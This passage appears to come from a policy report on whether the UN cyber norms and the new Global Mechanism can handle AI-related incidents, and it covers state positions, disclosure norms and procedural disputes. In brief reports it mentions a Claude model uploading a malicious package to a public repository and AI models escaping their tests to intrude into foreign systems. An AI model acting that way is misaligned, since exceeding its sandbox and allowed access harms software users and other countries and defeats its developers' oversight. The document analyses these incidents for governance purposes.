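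In one of the incidents, a Claude model uploaded a malicious package to a public repository, which directly affected the software supply chain. Norm (i) clearly covers the integrity of that supply chain, but it is again addressed to governments, which should take reasonable steps and are left to deal with the company. The experts wrote in paragraph 59 only that states should encourage the private sector to "play an appropriate role". According to Digital Watch, Türkiye pointed out in July 2025 that the private sector's responsibilities were still not well defined.

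### Weak cryptography and whom to tell

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), they said they had told the US government first. They named no algorithms, withheld their methods, and said there was no immediate threat to the public.

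No attack had taken place, so the relevant norm is (j), on reporting vulnerabilities. In paragraphs 60 to 64, the experts recommended a coordinated disclosure process and clear guidance on who does what. They suggested that this guidance cover which technical information to publish and how to handle sensitive data. They did not call for publishing everything immediately, and there is good reason to withhold details that attackers could use before defenders are ready. The companies' caution appears consistent with the norm.

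The norm is less clear about what the US government should do next. States should share information on "available remedies", and the general remedy, moving to post-quantum cryptography, is already public. The companies said the weaknesses do not affect the newer American post-quantum standards, and states had agreed in the Final Report to prepare for the move. A country that does not know which algorithms are weak can still start replacing the old ones, but it cannot tell which of its systems to update first.

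Some governments know more about these weaknesses than others. Britain's cybersecurity agency, after a briefing from the United States, confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms in current use, as The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026). The experts did not say how soon a government with such knowledge should share it, or with whom, and they did not clearly forbid it to exploit the weakness in the meantime. In paragraph 58(c), under norm (i), they only suggested that states consider prohibiting "the exploitation of vulnerabilities in ICT products", which refers to products rather than algorithms. There is no public evidence that the United States has exploited these weaknesses. A government that has not been told about them has no agreed procedure for asking.

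The guidance also works best when a product has one maker that can issue a fix, but a weak algorithm may be part of thousands of products, some from companies that no longer exist. In July 2025, El Salvador supported including norm (j) among the confidence-building measures, which could have given it more attention. The Netherlands, the European Union and Israel opposed this, and Israel objected that delegates had not discussed the idea in substance. States restated several norms individually in paragraph 34 of the Final Report, but not (j) or (b).

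### Whether the existing rules are enough

Most of the states that spoke about norms in 2023 thought the existing ones were sufficient and wanted to concentrate on implementing them. Dominioni and Persi Paoli cite the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada, Israel and the United States, among others. Canada, Switzerland and New Zealand denied that cyberspace is unusual enough to need a different legal approach. These statements were about ICTs in general, but the reasoning extends naturally to AI. Canada, Germany, Estonia, Poland and the United States added that the real problem is that states do not comply with what they have already accepted, and a government that ignores the current rules might well ignore new ones.

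This is a good answer when a state uses AI to do something the rules already cover, but a weaker one for the escaped models. Even if every government had fully complied with norms (c) and (f), that would not have prevented those intrusions, because the rules are about what states do and know.

A second option is to keep the norms as they are and agree on how they apply. The 2021 GGE did this for all 11 norms, and diplomats call the result an "additional layer of understanding". The United States, Singapore and Kazakhstan proposed more guidance of this kind as threats changed, although Dominioni and Persi Paoli do not connect these proposals to AI in particular. Germany, Singapore, the United States and South Korea also favoured using invented scenarios to work through legal questions. In an exercise about an AI model that escapes a test in one country and disrupts a company in another, governments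 would quickly see where they disagree.

Guidance seems the best fit for two of the three cases. States could agree, for instance, that a government should pass on a warning about an escaped model within a set time, or that the first government to hear of a serious cryptographic weakness should involve others once it is safe to do so. Neither step would need a new norm. Guidance would do much less about the espionage campaign, because governments spy and do not want to stop.

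Other states wanted new norms, and Dominioni and Persi Paoli quote two of their proposals about AI. In March 2024 South Africa called for a norm "to protect against AI-powered cyber operations and attacks on AI systems". The quoted wording doesn't specify who should do what. In December 2024 Bangladesh made a more specific proposal, that states ensure that AI built into ICT systems in their territories is "transparent and accountable, not biased". This would give governments a task, but the reference to bias would probably revive the complaint that AI takes the talks beyond their mandate.

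Bangladesh made another proposal at the same session that did not mention AI but would have been more relevant to the escaped models. It wanted states to take measures to prevent and "hold accountable non-State actors, including private entities", operating from their territory. Iran had earlier proposed something similar for companies, including online platforms, whose activities affect other countries. China proposed in 2023 that countries commit to the non-proliferation of "offensive cyber technology", which could cover an AI system built for hacking. That commitment would be difficult to apply to a general-purpose model, since defenders use the same model to find and fix flaws.

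The proposal for a binding treaty is broader than any of these. Russia put forward a concept for a UN convention on international information security, co-sponsored by Belarus, Cuba, North Korea, Nicaragua, Syria and Venezuela. Pakistan and Iran also supported a universal legal instrument. Russia argued that voluntary norms benefit the states with the most advanced ICT capabilities, and Russia, Cuba and Nicaragua questioned whether the norms could work when technology changes so fast. Neither the proposed convention nor these arguments were specifically about AI.

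A treaty would remove the objection that states can disregard the norms without breaking the law. But in these three cases the problem is that the existing rules do not settle when spying is unlawful, what a government owes others after a private accident, or who should be told about a dangerous discovery. Treaty negotiators would have to resolve the same questions, with more at stake for each government. Brazil, the Philippines and Egypt took the more patient view that states could discuss how existing law applies while also working on new rules, and that the discussion might eventually lead to such work.

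Part of the disagreement is over whether the diligence expected in norm (c) is already legally binding. The Netherlands, the European Union and Iran treated it as a legal obligation, while Israel and Portugal treated it as voluntary. If it is binding, a state that knowingly lets others launch AI-enabled attacks from its territory may already be breaking the law.

### The new norms and the checklist in 2025

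States adopted none of the proposed norms. In paragraph 36 of the Final Report, they reaffirmed that they could develop additional norms over time while implementing the existing ones, and noted that several proposals were still under discussion, without listing them. According to Digital Watch, an earlier draft had recommended compiling and circulating the proposals. The final recommendations provide only for further discussion of rules, norms and principles in general. In 2024 states had separately recommended continuing to discuss "possible additional norms", so this was a small setback for South Africa and Bangladesh.

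The Voluntary Checklist of Practical Actions also remained unfinished. States had asked Gafoor for a draft in 2023, and it became Annex A of the 2024 UN progress report. Most of its steps come from the 2021 experts' guidance, sometimes in firmer language. For example, the experts wrote that states "could also consider" legal protections for security researchers, while the checklist uses the words "put in place".

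In 2024 states aimed to reach a consensus recommendation on the checklist by July 2025. The United Kingdom and Ireland praised the checklist at the final session, but Russia and Iran opposed adopting it and argued that delegates had not fully discussed it. States agreed instead to keep discussing and updating it in the Global Mechanism, "with a view to its finalization".

A ministry could use the checklist to set up a procedure for notifying another government about an attack, or to require software suppliers to build in security. The checklist gives no advice on containing AI tests or on getting a company to report an escape. States described it in 2024 as a "living document", so they could add such steps without renegotiating the norms.

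## What the Global Mechanism can do about AI

If states want to add AI to the norms checklist or agree on how the norms apply to it, the Global Mechanism is now the obvious place. They wrote its rules in annex C of the UN's 2024 progress report and annex I of its 2025 Final Report. The General Assembly endorsed the 2024 report in resolution 79/237. It endorsed the Final Report in resolution 80/16, according to UNODA, the UN disarmament office, which acts as the Mechanism's secretariat.

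The Mechanism works in five-year cycles. In each of the first four years, states hold a plenary session of about a week and another week of meetings in two dedicated thematic groups. In the fifth year (2030 in the current cycle), they hold a review conference and can change the structure. The plenary goes through the five parts of the framework in turn, from threats to capacity-building. One thematic group deals with "specific challenges" in ICT security and the other with capacity-building, and both can draw on all five parts. Delegates can join the groups remotely, and the UN treats such hybrid meetings as informal. Only the plenary makes decisions, and it makes all of them by consensus.

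Neither annex mentions AI. In annex C, states told the Mechanism to address "existing and potential threats" and described it as a flexible process that could evolve with "developments in the ICT environment". A delegate who wants to discuss AI can cite both phrases and the paragraphs on AI in the last two OEWG reports, but states did not give AI its own agenda item or group.

EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT security* is more hopeful. It argues that the OEWG had no mandate to address AI, which is too strong, since states discussed AI there as a threat to ICT security. It also argues that the Mechanism's permanence and versatile structure were meant to make room for fast-changing technologies. The point about permanence is more convincing, because a government that blocks a text on AI one year will face the subject again the next, whereas in the OEWG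 it could wait for the mandate to run out.

The General Assembly had told the OEWG to submit a progress report every year, so states had to agree on some wording about threats each July, which helped AI into the earlier reports. Under the annexes, the Mechanism reports to the First Committee, the Assembly's disarmament committee, and the Chair may propose decisions during a plenary. But the annexes don't oblige states to negotiate a new description of threats each year.

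### How a proposal on AI could become a recommendation

Suppose a government wants states to notify each other when an AI model breaks into foreign systems by accident. Its proposal would probably take this route:

| Step | Who acts | Can one state stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Getting AI onto the agenda of the group on specific challenges | The Chair, after consulting states | Disputed |
| Sending a draft recommendation to the plenary | The group's co-facilitators, "in consultation with States" | Not formally, but they need not send a draft that states dispute |
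| Adopting the recommendation | The plenary | Yes |
| Endorsing it | The General Assembly | No, because the Assembly can vote |

The rules are vague about the first two steps. States agreed that the groups would have a "rotating agenda of specific issues" but did not agree on who would choose the issues. At the July plenary, China argued that states should either agree on the topics by consensus or each be free to raise their own. It said that if the Chair picked the topics with the most support, consensus would turn into a kind of voting. South Korea was ready to support the Chair's proposals if she had consulted widely.

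Brazil and Kiribati asked for a clear procedure for bringing the groups' recommendations to the plenary. Germany suggested sending written recommendations only if states had already agreed on them in the months between the two meetings. That would make adoption easier but also give every government an earlier and less public chance to object.

States could also set up a temporary thematic group on AI under paragraph 11 of annex I, but this too requires consensus. A government that cannot get consensus in the Mechanism could take its text to the First Committee, where a majority is enough. But its opponents would not have accepted the resulting resolution, and the framework gets most of its political weight from the fact that no state objected to it.

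Even without opposition, the process is slow. A draft the thematic groups produce in December 2026 cannot reach the plenary before 2027, while AI developers release new models every few months.

### The disputes over procedure in 2026

States held an organisational session on 30 and 31 March and elected Egriselda López, El Salvador's ambassador to the UN, as Chair by acclamation. Digital Watch's *1st meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism* records that in her opening remarks she listed AI, ransomware and attacks on critical infrastructure among the threats that call for collective work. It also reports that many delegations wanted to focus on carrying out the existing framework rather than creating new norms. The session ended without agreement on an agenda or on the co-facilitators, the diplomats who run the thematic groups.

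States adopted the agenda on 20 July, the first day of the plenary, according to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*. It covers the plenaries of 2026 and 2027. López also confirmed her co-facilitators: Australia and Egypt for the group on specific challenges, and Malaysia and the Netherlands for the group on capacity-building. Nicaragua and Venezuela argued that states should have elected them or approved them by consensus. China said that nobody had appointed facilitators without consensus since the talks began in 1998. López kept her choices. The African Group supported her, as did Germany, which regarded the appointments as the Chair's prerogative. The episode matters for AI because it shows that the Chair can sometimes proceed despite objections when the rules leave a question open.

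### What states said about AI in July

Most of the delegations that spoke about threats on the afternoon of 20 July brought up AI. The source is the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), an automatic transcript that is not an official record. Many of these delegations repeated points from the OEWG reports about speed, scale and lower barriers to entry. Cuba did not mention AI and called again for a binding treaty.

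Some of the concerns were more specific than anything in the agreed texts. Switzerland said AI models were overwhelming software providers, especially the maintainers of open-source software, which put timely repairs at risk. This is a problem even when the people who find the flaws mean well. The European Union said attackers were using new AI models to exploit vulnerabilities almost as soon as someone discovered them. Vanuatu, which cyclones and an earthquake have hit in recent years, described how a fake evacuation notice could send people towards danger.

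Several governments also discussed AI systems as targets of attack. Mexico's concerns included the security of models, the integrity of data and the AI supply chain, because critical infrastructure increasingly depends on AI. Colombia and Estonia also raised attacks on AI systems. Singapore suggested organizing the subject by treating AI as a threat to address, a tool to work with and a target to defend.

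Türkiye had the most detailed proposals. It asked the Mechanism to consider:

- shared assessments of the risks from AI-enabled threats;
- voluntary norms and safeguards for developing and deploying highly capable models;
- responsible access to the most sensitive capabilities;
- structured sharing of information about AI-enabled incidents;
- closer links with international work on AI governance.

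Shared risk assessments would be the easiest of these to agree on, since discussing threats is already part of the Mechanism's job. Sharing information about incidents would be more useful, because the existing norms do not clearly cover reports of accidental intrusions. Norms for developing models would be much harder to agree on. They would apply mainly to what companies do before any cyber operation, and they fit badly with Türkiye's own condition that measures should be technology-neutral.

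The proposal on access could also divide developing countries. Algeria warned that if only a few actors continue to hold advanced AI-enabled cyber capabilities, the digital divide may become "a security divide". Rules that keep dangerous capabilities from criminals might also prevent governments with weak defences from getting useful ones. Türkiye did not explain who would decide on access.

Switzerland opposed new norms and confidence-building measures specific to AI because it considered the existing ones broad enough. It did want the Mechanism to develop a common understanding of the risks and to consider how states can use AI responsibly. Estonia said that the Mechanism was not the place to negotiate rules on AI governance but should not ignore how AI affects cyber threats. Both states accepted that AI belongs in the discussion, so their positions are much milder than the mandate objection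 of 2023. UNIDIR lists a request not to duplicate other UN work on AI among the main points of the debate.

Other delegations wanted the thematic groups to discuss AI. South Africa asked for AI-driven threats to be among the priorities in December, and Italy proposed the connection between AI and cybersecurity as a topic. Brazil wanted detailed discussions leading to consensus recommendations on new threats. It also wanted to bring in work that groups of like-minded states were doing outside the UN, including on AI and cybersecurity. It argued that these groups reach too few countries to deal with a problem that crosses borders.

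### The agenda for December

The thematic groups are due to meet from 7 to 11 December 2026. López circulated a first proposal for topics on 31 August and guiding questions on 16 November. UNIDIR gives the topic for the group on specific challenges as "Emerging ICT threats and impacts of technological developments affecting critical infrastructure". The capacity-building group will discuss the basic capacities that states need to protect critical infrastructure and carry out the framework.

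The title does not name AI, although "technological developments" includes it. The wording looks like a compromise. In July, South Korea and Germany named critical infrastructure and ransomware as the topics with broad support, while the European Union and Ireland wanted to discuss attacks on hospitals. A general title lets each of them raise its own concern and gives China less reason to complain that the Chair has favored some countries' topics.

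The focus on critical infrastructure limits discussion of AI more than the failure to name AI does. Delegates can easily discuss an AI-enabled attack on a power grid, or post-quantum cryptography for a bank. But an AI-enabled espionage campaign against technology companies fits only if the victims count as critical infrastructure, which each state decides for itself. The same is true of accidental intrusions by AI models. These two kinds of incident have raised the hardest questions about the norms, and both could get little discussion.

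### Other UN forums that deal with AI

The General Assembly began separate work on military AI in December 2024 with resolution 79/239, which asked the Secretary-General to collect views on the subject, particularly on uses other than lethal autonomous weapons. This work could cover a military cyber unit that uses AI, but not a criminal gang or a company whose test goes wrong. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons are narrower still, since they concern weapons that can select and attack targets without further human intervention.

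The Assembly also created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and limited both to non-military matters. Both are better suited than the Global Mechanism to questions about how companies build and test models. The UN cybercrime convention, which the Assembly adopted in December 2024, requires governments to criminalize hacking and help each other obtain electronic evidence. Those duties can help against criminals who use AI, but the convention does not set rules for governments' cyber operations against each other.

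A peacetime operation by an intelligence agency is therefore hard to place in any of these forums, which is the best argument for dealing with it in the Mechanism. Estonia called the Mechanism the only universal forum for cyber threats that affect international peace and security. Its members also have 11 norms and a directory of contacts to work with, whereas a new forum would first have to negotiate its own. *From Cyberspace to AI* (Lopez Conte, 2026) examines what the cyber talks can teach people working on military AI.

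The case against addressing AI through the Mechanism is that it is slow, any state can block its decisions, and most of its delegates are not specialists in AI. It also has little influence over the causes of some incidents. If a model escapes because a company failed to isolate a test, better rules for testing would help more than another statement about threats.

A division of labour would address much of this. The Mechanism could deal with how governments use AI in cyber operations and whom they warn when something goes wrong, and leave standards for building and testing models to other bodies. López is well placed to keep this work separate because she also co-chairs the Global Dialogue, a role Switzerland noted with approval. But her term as Chair of the Mechanism lasts two years, and the annexes do not require her successor to have the same connection.

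### Whether AI companies can take part

AI developers hold much of the evidence about AI-enabled operations, and the Mechanism's rules make it easier for them to speak in the thematic groups than in the plenary.

A company that wants to attend the plenary has to apply for accreditation, and a single state can block it by objecting. The objecting state must identify itself to the Chair but need not give a reason. The Chair then consults for up to three months, and the company is admitted only if the state withdraws its objection or states agree by consensus to admit it. Accreditation lasts for the rest of the five-year cycle. An accredited company can speak in a session set aside for outside organizations, and sometimes after states have finished.

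During the OEWG, the foundation ICT4Peace supported a proposal from Canada and Chile, backed by 40 states, to allow a majority vote as a last resort. It also wanted to require states to explain their objections. States adopted neither idea.

Both Russia and Western governments used the rule in 2026. Italy said Russia had objected to four organizations whose contributions Italy had drawn on in its own statement. Estonia, supported by the European Union, objected to the Russian security company Positive Technologies and published a letter explaining why. The European Union said the company was supporting Russian cyber operations. China suggested that interested countries could meet non-governmental organizations in another room.

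An AI company that has published evidence against a government, as Anthropic did in its espionage report, would be likely to draw an objection. The rules also require outside organizations to avoid "politicizing issues", and an accused government could easily say that naming it breaks this rule. An American or European company might therefore have to choose between keeping its access and presenting its most relevant findings.

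Outsiders have a better chance of taking part in the thematic groups. Global Partners Digital (2026), a civil society organization, notes that they can attend under the UN's usual practice for informal meetings, although it considers access to the plenary essential too. States also nominate experts to a pool that briefs the groups, so a government could nominate an engineer from an AI company. China insisted that the topics should determine which experts the Mechanism invites, which gives AI specialists a good case for being invited in December.

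If companies attend, the groups can give governments without their own AI specialists a chance to question them. Attendance would not make companies disclose more than they want to. They can already publish their findings without the UN, and they may have commercial or legal reasons to withhold the rest.

### Whether states will share what they know

During the OEWG, Kenya proposed a repository where states could share information about cyber threats. States did not include it in the threat section of the Final Report or in the annex on the Mechanism. They agreed to build an online portal, but its initial purposes are to serve as the Mechanism's website, give practical information about events and help states share best practices and information on capacity-building. Brazil still supported a repository in July 2026.

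The need is greatest in small countries. Nauru, which got its first international submarine cable in 2025, asked for threat assessments in plain terms and early warnings that reach small administrations. A repository could have helped with both. For example, a description of an AI-enabled attack on one country's hospitals might let another country prepare, even if that country could not have investigated the attack on its own.

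Governments also have reasons to withhold such information. A report on a successful attack reveals weaknesses, and a report on how a state discovered an attack may reveal its intelligence sources. In July, Cuba supported exchanging information, but only if this did not expose a state's capacities. A detailed account of how an attacker misused an AI model could also help others do the same. States would probably share general descriptions first, and technical details only with governments they trust.

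States already have a modest way to practise, because in the Final Report they asked UNODA to hold regular simulation exercises. They also agreed to keep discussing a template for messages between the contacts in the global directory. Nigeria wanted the thematic groups to use scenarios as well. An exercise about an escaped AI model would show which official receives the warning and what information that official needs, without any government having to reveal a real incident.
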